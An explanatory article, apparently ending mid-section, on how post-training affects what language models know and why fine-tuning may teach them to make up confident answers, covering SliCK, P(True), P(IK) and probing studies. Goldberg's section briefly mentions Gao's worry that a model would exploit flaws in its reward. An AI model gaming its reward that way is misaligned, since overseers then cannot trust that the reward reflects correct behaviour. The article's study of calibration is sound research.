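# Teaching a language model to know what it knows: post-training, new facts and hallucination

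## What does it mean for a model to know what it knows?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers build the model in two phases. In pre-training, they run a huge amount of text through the network and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to give the actual next token a higher probability. The result is a base model. Its weights come to store many facts, because a network that has stored the capital of France is better at predicting the word after "The capital of France is". A base model doesn't reliably answer questions, because it only continues text. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, since web pages contain both. Post-training is all the later training that turns the base model into an assistant. Developers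 must decide whether to use post-training to teach the model new facts or only to improve how it uses the facts it already has.

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate responses in example dialogues written by people or other models. The objective is still next-token prediction. Preference optimisation often follows. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, and training makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model samples its own responses to a prompt, a reward function scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more probable, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*). The stages overlap in practice, since developers commonly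 train a reward model on preferences and then use it to score responses in RL.

The difference between SFT and RL matters for facts because an SFT example's response comes from outside the model and may contain a fact the base model never learned, whereas RL starts from what the model already produces.

### Parametric knowledge and calibration

Parametric knowledge is the facts a model can produce from its weights, without a document or a search. The usual test is closed-book question answering, where the model gets a factual question and nothing else. Here, a model "knows" a fact if it can produce it under a stated test, and the tests differ from study to study. A fact is unknown if the base model cannot produce it under the test in use. Knowledge in this sense comes in degrees, since the same model may answer one phrasing of a question correctly and another incorrectly.

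Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a model answers 100 trivia questions and gives each answer an 80 percent chance of being right. It is well calibrated if about 80 answers are right, and overconfident if only 50 are. A model can be perfectly calibrated but inaccurate, for example if it gives every answer a 5 percent chance of being right and gets 5 out of 100 right. A model may express confidence as a number or through wording such as "Obviously" or "I'm not sure, but". It may also decline to answer because it lacks the knowledge, which researchers call abstention.

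Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) argue in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that if a model gives calibrated answers to questions of the form "do you know the answer to X?", it must have some information about what it knows. This is a modest sense of "knowing what it knows", since it requires only that the model be more confident on questions it will get right than on those it will get wrong.

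### Lost facts and invented answers

People use "hallucination" for any false factual statement that a model presents as true, but the word covers two different failures. In the first, fine-tuning makes a model get a fact wrong that the base model knew. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuned a model on made-up facts, among them that a fictional city, Bergadena, is in Greece. Afterwards the model gave wrong answers about real cities such as Milan, which it had placed correctly before. In the second, a model invents an answer because it never knew the fact. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, asked a base model "Where is Benedict located?" The expected answer is Hubbard County, but the model answered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas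 on different tries, and never gave the right place.

Both studies measure lost facts. Kaplan and colleagues explicitly define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. A user who complains that a chatbot makes things up has more likely seen an answer the model invented than a fact it lost, and fixing one problem may not fix the other.

A wrong answer also does not prove that the fact has gone from the weights, because the prompt may have failed to elicit it. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) took three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and picked out questions that each model answered correctly on all six attempts. They then changed the prompt but not the weights, and 4 to 24 percent of the answers became wrong, depending on the model and the prompt. One altered prompt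 only told the model to be factual and precise, yet under it Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. Adding an instruction to answer factually despite any flaws in the surrounding text recovered the right answer in 9 to 51 percent of these cases, compared with at most 3.2 percent of cases where the model had never produced the right answer.

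### The principle and the two works behind it

The best-known statement of the principle is in Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3, a family of models whose weights anyone can download. In discussing factuality, Meta's researchers write that post-training should "align the model to 'know what it knows' rather than ...". They applied the principle by probing what the model knew and generating training data to match, including refusals. They cite two works for the principle, on rather different subjects.

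Gekhman and colleagues studied how a model learns facts from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data. The model was slow to learn facts it didn't already know, and as it learned them, it began to lose ones it did know. They conclude that fine-tuning may be more useful for improving how a model uses its existing knowledge than for adding to it, which is close to Meta's wording.

The other is older and hardly concerns teaching facts. Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, worked on BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters. When asked whether a kilogram of feathers or a kilogram of stone was heavier, it might confidently choose the feathers. The researchers asked the bot trivia questions, and annotators judged whether each reply was correct and whether it sounded confident. Of 3,793 replies in the final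 test, 1,062 sounded confident, and only 13.7 percent of those were correct.

Their stated aim was to match expressed confidence to correctness "rather than increase that correctness". They first trained a calibrator, a small network that uses the question, the reply and the bot's internal states to estimate the probability that the reply is correct. Then they fine-tuned the bot to restate a reply at a requested level of confidence while keeping its content. The system requested confident wording if the calibrator's estimate exceeded 0.375 and doubtful wording otherwise. With this system, 38.9 percent of the confident replies were correct. Overall accuracy went from 4.8 to 5.1 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

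In the counts behind those percentages, confident replies fell from 1,062 to 72, and those that were also correct fell from about 145 to 28. The system improved by hedging almost everything, which is the right policy because the bot is wrong 95 percent of the time.

It is less clear that the predictions relied on the bot's own knowledge. Calibrators given only the question predicted correctness almost as well as the full version, and so did BERT, a separate language model with no access to the bot's internal states. A predictor can evidently learn which kinds of question are hard without that access. Kadavath and colleagues, who name this study as perhaps the closest to their own, raise the same concern about their experiments, that a model that seems to predict what it knows may be predicting how hard the question is in general.

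### Two claims in one sentence

Meta's sentence contains two claims. One is that post-training should not add facts, and the other is that it should make a model's answers, and the confidence it expresses in them, reflect what it already knows. Either claim can be true without the other.

The first claim depends on the empirical premise that adding facts does damage. Kaplan and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the damage is unavoidable. They measured accuracy on facts that the base model knew and the fine-tuning data left out. Under ordinary SFT on a mixture of known and unknown facts, this accuracy fell about 15 points from its peak. When they added a penalty for drifting from the outputs of an earlier snapshot of the model, it fell about 2 points, and the model learned nearly as many of the new facts. If that result holds more widely, the first claim becomes a warning about one way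 of training. The second claim would be unaffected, because a model with newly added facts would still need to signal which of its answers deserve trust.

A developer can also follow the first claim but not the second. An SFT set might contain ten thousand questions that the base model can already answer, each paired with a plain, confident answer. This set would teach the model no new facts, but it would also contain no example of what to do with a question the model cannot answer. The model may well then answer Benedict-type questions in the same assured tone it uses for Paris. The work of Mielke and colleagues bears only on the second claim, since their calibrator could be used even with a model that had recently learned half its facts.

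### Is post-training only about style?

A related idea, the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, is often mentioned alongside the principle. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *LIMA*. It holds that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pre-training, and that alignment (here, turning it into a helpful assistant) teaches it which style and format to use with people. To test this, they fine-tuned a base model of 65 billion parameters on 1,000 examples, 750 from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and 250 written by hand, with no RL. Crowd workers compared its responses to 300 prompts with those of other systems. They judged LIMA's response as good or better 43 percent of the time against GPT-4, 58 percent against Google's Bard, and 65 percent against OpenAI's DaVinci003, which was trained with RL from human feedback.

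The hypothesis describes what post-training does, while Meta's principle prescribes what it should do, and the two fit together less well than they seem to. A rule against adding facts is needed only if post-training can add them, and so can teach more than style. LIMA's success shows that a thousand examples are enough to produce responses people like, but it doesn't show what more examples, or different ones, would teach.

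Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) challenged the strong form of the hypothesis in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on increasing amounts of data for maths, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions, and found that accuracy rose roughly as a power of the number of examples. In maths and multi-step questions, formatting errors mostly levelled off by 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling. They also trained Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 maths examples. The LIMA version solved 14.7 percent of a set of grade-school maths problems, and the maths version solved 46.5 percent. Yet a GPT-4o judge, using LIMA's own comparison prompt, preferred the LIMA version's responses 84.4 percent of the time. This considerably weakens the original evidence, at least for tasks with a right answer,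 because judges in a preference test can favour a response for its style and miss its errors.

The same researchers tried adding facts directly by fine-tuning the model on a question and answer about each of 100 news events from after March 2023, when its pre-training data ends. They then asked questions that required the new fact and one further step, such as naming the father of the artist with Spotify's most streamed song of 2023. Accuracy rose from 12 to 37 percent for the base model, and from 27 to 55 percent for a version they had first trained to reason in steps. The second version's 27 percent before training on the news suggests that some answers were guessable. Both versions still misstated many of the events after training. The experiment shows that post-training can put usable facts into a model, but the researchers did not check whether the model lost other facts.

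Defenders of the hypothesis have since narrowed it. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that critics and supporters were talking past each other because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities". They measure instead how much information it takes to adapt a model with weights θ to a task T at a performance level δ, which is the length of the shortest program P that does it:

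$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\, \mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta \,\}$$

The hypothesis is then that, for many hard tasks, this length is small once the program can use a pre-trained model. Nobody can compute the minimum exactly, but any working program gives an upper bound. The pre-trained models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 percent on the same kind of grade-school maths, and a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the largest model's score to 72.2 percent. The last few points may require a much longer program, which is how they reconcile the hypothesis with the finding of Raghavendra and colleagues that more data keeps helping. They give a similar reply to *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), which counted as superficial only what a model can do after its output layer is trained, and found that reasoning needed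 more. They show that adjusting that layer is an inefficient way to adapt a model.

The tasks tested were maths, translation and instruction following, and unknown facts should behave differently on this measure. A few hundred bytes can switch on a skill that the weights already support, but they cannot hold a thousand unrelated facts that the weights lack, because each fact needs its own bits. So even if the hypothesis is roughly right about skills, it is little help in deciding whether a developer can, or should, add facts.

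There is a similar dispute in research on RL. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes making existing behaviour more reliable from extending what a model can do, and argues that the choice between SFT and RL does not determine which happens. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that this depends on the base model. In Qu's experiments with small models on synthetic tasks, RL could fail to teach a combination of skills even when the model had mastered every component skill, if the model never produced a complete solution that could be rewarded.

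In the experiment closest to teaching a model a fact, Clay and colleagues used RL to train models to produce one exact film quotation. When only the complete quotation earned a reward, a model that started out producing it about 3.5 percent of the time learned to do so reliably, but one that started at about 0.5 percent never did. They also show that partial credit for near misses can let a model learn the quotation even when its starting probability is negligible. But the grader must already contain the quotation to give partial credit for it, so in that case the new information reaches the model through the reward.

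## Why might training on correct answers teach a model to make things up?

An entirely accurate response in an SFT set can still be a bad example if its writer knew something the model doesn't. Between 2021 and 2023, three people developed this idea into what is now the standard explanation of why fine-tuning might encourage a model to make up answers. The explanation starts from a general weakness of behaviour cloning, which trains a model to make an expert's recorded actions as probable as possible. SFT is behaviour cloning in which the actions are written responses.

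### Imitating someone who knows more

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, set out the argument in December 2021. The person who writes a demonstration knows some piece of information, h, that is missing from the prompt, and the response x depends on it. The model has to predict x without h. The best it can do is to consider each value h might have, work out what the demonstrator would write in that case, and weight the result by how likely that value is:

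$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Here P(x|h) is the probability that a demonstrator who knew h would write x, and P(h) is the probability the model assigns to h, given the prompt. Sampling a response from P(x) is mathematically the same as drawing a value of h from P(h) and then writing what a demonstrator who knew that value would write. In effect, the model guesses the missing information and then writes as if that guess were known.

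Suppose the prompt asks where a minor painter was born, and the base model's belief is spread evenly over ten towns. The demonstrators look up the answer to every such question, so they always name a town without hedging. Each town has P(h) = 0.1, and a demonstrator who knew the town would name it with probability 1. The sum therefore gives each confident answer a probability of 0.1 and "I don't know" a probability of zero, so the model always names a town and is right one time in ten.

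Hedging would make the model worse at imitating the demonstrations. The training loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the demonstrated answer. With a probability of 0.1 on each of the ten towns, the average loss is ln 10, or about 2.3. If the model moved half its probability to "I don't know", each town would get 0.05, and the loss would rise to ln 20, or about 3.0. No demonstration contains "I don't know", so training pushes the probability of that answer towards zero.

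In one sense this model is perfectly calibrated, since it gives each town a 10 percent chance and each is right 10 percent of the time. But its wording is overconfident, because a user sees one sampled sentence, stated as flatly as a fact the model has learned, without the nine alternatives.

In Gao's own example, a person with more common sense than the model seldom needs to ask for help, so a model that imitates this person seldom asks either, although it needs to ask more often. Differences in skill can cause the same error, since someone good at mental arithmetic uses a calculator less often than the model should. If the model knows more than the person, the error reverses, and the model gathers information it doesn't need or performs below its ability. Gao thought overconfidence was the more dangerous error because it is hard to notice. If a developer forgets to put something necessary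 in the prompt, the model fills the gap without any sign that it has done so. He expected the problem to persist even in superhuman models, because the imitation objective doesn't reward calibration.

### Schulman's version

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the argument to chatbots in a talk at UC Berkeley in April 2023. As The Decoder reported, he described a base model as containing something like a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts. In fine-tuning, the model learns a function that reads from this graph and produces answers. Suppose the fine-tuning data contains the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with the answer "Sci-Fi". The graph already holds that fact, so the model learns only to give the correct answer. Now suppose the data also contains a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, with the correct answer "Solo", but the graph doesn't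 hold that fact. Training on this example teaches the model to answer even when it doesn't have the fact.

Gao and Schulman explain guessing slightly differently. Gao argues that the training objective teaches a model to guess whenever the demonstrator knows more than the model does, while Schulman attributes guessing to the particular training examples whose answers the model doesn't know. The difference matters to a developer who deletes every unknown fact from the SFT set. Deletion removes examples like the Han Solo one, but the remaining demonstrations still show someone answering every question. Schulman also wanted demonstrations that express uncertainty or challenge a false premise, followed by RL to teach the model when to do so.

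Schulman also predicted that fine-tuning small open models on the outputs of stronger ones would teach them to hallucinate more, because those outputs would contain many facts the small models didn't know. Developers had begun to do this with models such as Alpaca, which was trained on answers from an OpenAI model.

Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, tested this with the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's LLaMA. Each model answered a large set of trivia questions. The researchers then built training targets for each model, using the correct answer where the model was right and "I don't know" where it was wrong. They fine-tuned the smaller model on its own targets and, separately, on the larger model's. On unseen questions, the smaller model gave more wrong answers when trained on the larger model's targets than when trained on its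 own. This was true after each of five passes through the data, and the increase averaged 125 percent.

The result fits the prediction, but the larger model's targets also include fewer "I don't know" answers, so they may simply teach the small model to attempt more questions. After one pass, the model trained on them attempted 1,678 more questions than the other, getting 1,185 more right and 493 more wrong. Much of the change was therefore a drop in refusals to answer questions the model could have answered correctly. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted was still lower than the other model's, at 88 percent compared with 91 after one pass and 87 percent compared with 94 after five. A fairer comparison would hold the number of "I don't know" targets constant and vary only which questions they belong to.

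### Goldberg's case for reinforcement learning

Later that month the language-technology researcher Yoav Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restated Schulman's argument and drew a stronger conclusion. Goldberg had wondered why chatbots needed RL when imitation is much easier. He was unconvinced by the common answer that imitation penalises a model for phrasing a good answer differently from the demonstrator, because supervised training works well in practice. A better answer is that a model that tries its own answers can learn which ones are wrong, whereas demonstrations show only what is right.

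The argument he considered most important applies only when a user asks a chatbot for knowledge and the answer must come from the model's weights. It doesn't apply when the user supplies a text to summarise or translate, or asks for a story. If the model knows the answer to a knowledge-seeking question, a demonstration teaches it to connect the question with what it knows. If it doesn't, the model may memorise that one answer, which is harmless but of little use, since the aim is to answer questions outside the training set. The model may instead generalise from the example, in which case it learns to make things up.

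Goldberg argued that in RL, a model gets less reward over many attempts for inventing answers than for using stored knowledge or abstaining, because invented answers are mostly wrong. Gao had already argued more abstractly that an overconfident agent gets less reward, so RL encourages calibration. Gao worried, though, that a model would exploit flaws in the reward. Goldberg noted that a model that never says "I don't know" can never be rewarded for saying it, so developers may need to train it on some supervised examples first, and it may then overuse the phrase.

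Goldberg's conclusion that developers "must use RL" for knowledge-seeking questions is too strong. He reasons that developers cannot tell which answers the model knows, but they can question the model before writing the targets. Wee and Baghdadi did this using supervised training alone, and their 7-billion-parameter model, trained on its own targets, was right on 87 to 94 percent of the questions it attempted. Goldberg does describe a real practical difficulty, since probing a model is harder for long answers that contain many facts. His definition of RL is also broad enough to cover any method that uses an external score.

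### Could fine-tuning simply store the fact?

Readers raised two serious objections in the comments under Goldberg's essay. One was that Schulman seems to treat the knowledge graph as fixed, with fine-tuning changing only how the model reads from it. But fine-tuning commonly updates weights throughout the network, and when it does, it can add "Solo" to the graph. One reader pointed out that training on the Han Solo question makes the answer "Solo" more probable the next time, which is what the developer wants. Another reader compared this to pre-training, which adds facts in the same way and, the reader assumed, does not teach a model to lie.

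The objection is right about the Han Solo question itself. But storing one answer doesn't help with the next film the model has never heard of, and the same weight updates that store "Solo" can also make the model more likely to answer that next question. Both effects can occur together, and their sizes have to be measured. Gekhman and colleagues found that models learn new facts slowly, so for much of the training the model is being trained to give answers it has not yet stored. Yet the errors in their study rose as the model learned the new facts. If the harm came only from a habit of guessing, one might expect much of it earlier, since a model can pick up the habit before it has memorised the answers.

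The comparison with pre-training is weaker, because pre-training is also imitation of people who know things the model doesn't. Gao's formula also applies to pre-training, and Gao reported the problem in GPT-2 and GPT-3 themselves. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that a model trained on biographies of invented people began, during training, to predict false details about others who were absent from the data. It made these predictions with some confidence, though less than for people it had seen. Vempala, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on theoretical work with OpenAI researchers, argues that pre-training "provably encourages hallucinations" and that post-training adds to them by penalising "I don't know" as heavily as an error.

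The base model was already guessing when it placed Benedict in four different states, so guessing probably doesn't start with SFT. SFT may add a consistent habit of answering.

### The InstructGPT figures

The other objection was empirical. InstructGPT was OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how they built it from GPT-3, first by SFT on human demonstrations and then by RL on human rankings of responses. A chart in the paper shows the SFT model hallucinating less than GPT-3, and less than the final model after RL. This looks like the opposite of what Schulman, himself one of the paper's authors, was arguing a year later. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, a blog post from January 2022, gives the numbers, combined across model sizes:

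| Measure | GPT-3 | After SFT | After SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up information on customers' prompts (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |

Ouyang and colleagues' chart counts only made-up information in closed-domain tasks such as summarisation, where the output should contain nothing that is missing from the input. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) notes that researchers commonly divide hallucinations into those that conflict with the text a model was given and those that contradict facts about the world. In closed-domain tasks the demonstrator and the model read the same text, so h is in the prompt and the model has nothing to guess. The imitation argument therefore gives no reason to expect SFT to do harm there, and the low rate of 7.8 percent is no evidence against the argument. One reader replied instead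 that the chart merges models of different sizes, and that SFT beats the RL version on hallucination only for the largest, but this leaves the large gap between GPT-3 and the SFT model unexplained.

TruthfulQA comes closer, with 817 questions that the model must answer from its weights, many of which invite a popular misconception. On the combined scores, SFT did about as well as GPT-3 and RL did better than both, as Goldberg would expect. But for the largest model under a basic question-and-answer prompt, SFT raised the share of true answers from 28 to 52 percent, while the share that were both true and informative rose only from 25 to 27 percent. Most of the gain came from answers that avoided falsehood by giving little information, so this SFT model had evidently not learned to guess at everything. RL without added pre-training data raised both shares to about 75 percent, although according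 to the paper's acknowledgements, the automatic scoring overstated the gains from RL. Questions about popular myths are also a poor test of what a model does when the fact was missing from its training data.

In the table, made-up information more than doubled between the SFT model and the final one, which is evidence against any simple claim that RL cures hallucination. What RL teaches depends on what the scorer rewards, and Ouyang and colleagues had told their raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness while collecting the training data.

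### What the argument predicts

The most direct test would be to run SFT on two copies of a base model, using the same questions, none of which the base model can answer. One copy would be trained to give the correct answers and the other to say "I don't know". If the imitation argument is right, the copy trained on correct answers should invent more answers to new questions that the base model also could not answer. Moving the "I don't know" targets to questions the model can answer, while keeping their number the same, should make it refuse questions it can answer and guess at those it can't. If only the number of these targets matters, the model has learned how often to answer but nothing about what it knows.

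The argument also predicts that the model's probabilities still reflect its uncertainty when its wording is confident. A model that gives ten towns equal probability will name different towns when asked repeatedly, whereas it should give the same answer each time for a fact it has learned well. Sampling several answers should therefore reveal many of the guesses. If training had removed the uncertainty, the model would repeat one wrong town every time.

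The argument's prediction about known facts is the hardest to reconcile with the evidence. If the base model knows that Milan is in Italy, P(h) is concentrated on Italy, and perfect imitation yields the right answer. Nothing in Gao's formula explains why learning about an invented city should make a model misplace Milan, yet Gekhman and colleagues, and later Kaplan and colleagues, measured this kind of loss. One could extend the argument by supposing that a model trained to give answers it doesn't know stops relying on its knowledge in general. That should damage its answers even on topics unrelated to the new facts. If the damage instead falls mainly on facts that resemble the new ones, interference between stored facts is the likelier cause.

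## How can one tell whether a model knows a fact?

A developer who wants to keep unknown facts out of the training data must first find out which facts the base model knows. Asking the model once isn't enough, because a right answer may be a lucky guess. In an example that Kadavath and colleagues credit to Owain Evans, a model asked to name a composite (non-prime) number between 1 and 100 will be right about 75 percent of the time if it picks at random. A wrong answer doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact either, because the prompt may have been unhelpful, as in the experiments of Simhi and colleagues, or the model may have sampled a wrong answer by chance.

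Nobody has an independent record of what a model's weights contain, so there is nothing to check a test of its knowledge against. Whoever designs the test has to choose how many times to ask about a fact, in what form, and how many right answers count as knowing it. These choices can change whether the same fact counts as known.

### Counting right answers: SliCK

For a 2024 study, Gekhman and colleagues devised SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge) to label tens of thousands of facts as known or unknown to PaLM 2-S, a Google base model. The facts come from EntityQuestions, a dataset of questions made from database entries using templates such as "Where is [X] located?"

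A base model only continues text, so each SliCK prompt starts with four solved questions of the same type to show the model what an answer should look like. Because the choice of examples affects the answer, the researchers use ten random sets. With each set, they collect one greedy answer, for which the model always picks the most probable token, and 16 sampled answers, for which it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. The temperature, T, controls the randomness and is 0 for greedy answers and 0.5 here for sampled ones. An answer counts as right only if it matches the expected answer exactly.

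This gives 10 greedy and 160 sampled answers per fact. The researchers write P<sub>Correct</sub> for the fraction that are right at a given temperature, and sort the facts into four categories:

| Category | Rule | Example question (expected answer) | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | P<sub>Correct</sub> = 1 at T = 0: every greedy answer is right | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
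| MaybeKnown | P<sub>Correct</sub> between 0 and 1 at T = 0: some greedy answers are right | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | P<sub>Correct</sub> = 0 at T = 0 but above 0 at T = 0.5: only sampled answers are ever right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
| Unknown | P<sub>Correct</sub> = 0 at both temperatures: no answer is right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

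The first three categories make up the Known facts. The paper's own counts for its training questions give slightly different shares, with 25 percent MaybeKnown and 34 percent Unknown. For the capital of Toledo District, the model's greedy answer was Belmopan with some sets of examples and Punta Gorda with others. For Scott McGrew, its greedy answers included film director and actor, and "journalist" appeared only in its sampled answers.

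Greedy decoding is deterministic and SliCK never changes the wording of the question, so the difference between HighlyKnown and MaybeKnown depends entirely on the solved examples in the prompt.

One right answer in 160 is enough for a fact to count as WeaklyKnown, so a model can easily earn that label by guessing when there are few plausible answers. Only 5 percent of the "Which country is [X] located in?" questions were labelled Unknown, compared with 53 percent of the "Where was [X] born?" questions. The model probably does know more about countries, but some of those Known labels are likely to come from guesses. Exact matching causes the opposite error. When the researchers checked 100 answers that the test had marked wrong, 10 were paraphrases of the expected answer or were more or less specific than it.

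The categories predict how a model behaves later. Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model on various sets of other facts, and no version answered more than 3.2 percent of the Unknown test questions correctly. When they stopped training at the best point, every version answered at least 95 percent of the HighlyKnown questions correctly. The Unknown label was less reliable with fewer than ten sets of examples, but using ten requires 170 runs of the model per fact, or more than 15 million for the whole dataset.

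### Asking the model: P(True) and P(IK)

SliCK needs an answer key. Two years earlier, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had tried having models assess themselves. In their first method, the model answers a question, such as naming George Washington as the first US president. The researchers then show it the question and this proposed answer in a new prompt, and ask whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model gives to (A).

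Computing this score doesn't require knowing the right answer. With the largest model tested, which had 52 billion parameters, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be right than answers in general. Without solved examples in the prompt, though, the scores stayed near 0.5 and were poorly calibrated. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them helped on questions with short answers.

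In their second method, the model is given only the question and estimates the chance that it will answer correctly. This estimate is called P(IK), for "I know". The researchers added an output to the network and trained it on trivia questions that the model had already answered 30 times each. If 20 of the 30 answers to a question were right, the question appeared in the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know".

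On new trivia questions, P(IK) was well calibrated. Given one question the model usually got right and one it usually didn't, P(IK) was higher for the first about 86 percent of the time (chance would be 50 percent). On a story-completion task, the figure for the same predictor, trained only on trivia, was just 61 percent. Also training it on that task and others raised the figure to 85 percent.

P(IK) also rises when the prompt includes a document that contains the answer, so it estimates whether the model can answer this prompt, which is not quite the same as whether its weights hold the fact. The researchers compared two models of similar ability but different pre-training data. Each model predicted its own results somewhat better than the other's, so P(IK) reflects more than a question's general difficulty.

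Gekhman and colleagues compared SliCK with P(True) by applying P(True) to the correct answer instead of the model's own. They labelled a fact Unknown if its score fell below a threshold, and tried every possible threshold. When both methods labelled the same share of test questions Unknown, the fine-tuned model correctly answered many more of P(True)'s Unknown questions than of SliCK's. SliCK was therefore better at finding facts the model would fail to produce. The researchers call this analysis preliminary. The comparison also favours SliCK because it measures whether the model produces correct answers, which is what SliCK tests, while P(True) tests whether the model can recognise them.

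### Testing the claims in a longer response

Real SFT data rarely consists of one-line answers. A response about dark matter may contain a dozen facts, some known to the base model and some not. *Stick to What You Know* describes a test for such responses and uses it to rewrite training responses so that they contain only claims the base model can recall.

A second, stronger model first splits the response into single claims and sets aside those that need no stored knowledge, such as opinions. For each remaining claim it writes five questions. The base model answers each question twice, and the stronger model judges whether each answer entails the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated. A claim counts as known if it meets two conditions:

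- at least two of the five questions get an answer that entails the claim;
- no more than two of the five questions get any answer that contradicts it.

The first condition guards against a question that gives the answer away. The second allows for vague questions that have several valid answers.

One training response contains the claim that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. All five questions about this claim asked for both the city and the year. Of the ten answers from Qwen3 4B, a small open base model, seven entailed the claim, which easily meets the first condition. The other three named Lwów, Kraków and Lublin. They came from three different questions, one more than the second condition allows, so the test classified the claim as unknown. Yet nine of the ten answers gave 1596, and the test accepted a separate claim that the capital moved from Kraków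 to Warsaw in 1596. The questions about that claim named Kraków as the old capital, which evidently helped the model answer.

Such cases are a minority. Of the 8,199 claims that the test classified as unknown for this model, 392 had at least six entailing answers out of ten. A more common problem is that the questions don't elicit the information in the claim. For 1,575 of the claims, no answer contradicted the claim, and the test classified them as unknown only because too few answers entailed them.

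This test is stricter than SliCK and, unlike SliCK, varies the wording of the question. SliCK classes a fact as Known if the model gets it right once in 170 tries, whereas the claim about Warsaw failed this test even though the model answered correctly seven times out of ten. A developer who reads that some share of a dataset is "unknown to the model" therefore needs to know which test produced the figure.

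Another rejected claim shows how hard it is to say what a model lacks. The claim was that dark matter makes up about 85 percent of the matter in the universe. All ten answers gave 27 percent, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy. One answer added that ordinary matter accounts for about 5 percent. Together these figures make dark matter 27/32, or about 84 percent, of all matter. The model could therefore supply both numbers needed to work out the claim, although none of its answers stated it.

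### Right answers that a model never gives

All the tests so far judge a model by its output. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether a model's internal states hold facts that its output doesn't show. To compare the two, they needed a definition of knowledge that works for both. They take a question q and a set Ω of pairs, each made up of a correct answer a and a plausible wrong answer ã. Any method S that scores answers then gives a degree of knowledge, which is the fraction of pairs where the correct answer scores higher:

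$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\big]$$

An external score uses only the probabilities the model gives to tokens. The researchers tried three: the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True). For an internal score, they trained a probe, which is a simple linear classifier. It reads the network's internal state after the network has processed a question and an answer, and estimates whether the answer is right. If the internal score gives a higher K than every external score, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

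The researchers tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers per question from each model and added the correct answer if it was missing. The probe had a higher K than any external score for every model and type of question, by 40 percent on average. The gap was 57 percent for Google's Gemma 2 but only 14 percent for Llama 3.

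One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The probability of generating the answer ranked three pairs correctly, P(True) ranked five, and the probe ranked all eight. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first, although Gemma never produced it in 1,000 tries.

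In 7.2 percent of questions, the model never sampled a correct answer and gave the expected answer a probability below 1 percent, but the probe still ranked that answer above every wrong candidate.

A trained probe may pick up something other than knowledge. Here, learning which questions are hard would not help the probe, because every comparison is between answers to the same question. It also can't have succeeded just by favouring likely answers, since these correct answers were extremely unlikely. However, partial knowledge, such as the author's nationality, may be enough for a model to rank the right author above a list of wrong ones, though it would not be enough to produce the name.

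### Encoded but not recalled

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) looked for the same gap without examining the model's internals, so they could study commercial systems whose weights are secret. They distinguished encoding a fact (having it stored) from recalling it. To test encoding, they recreated the context in which the fact probably appeared during pre-training. They showed the model a Wikipedia passage that stopped just before the answer and had it either continue the text or answer a question about the missing words. They counted a fact as encoded if most of the model's eight answers were right on either task.

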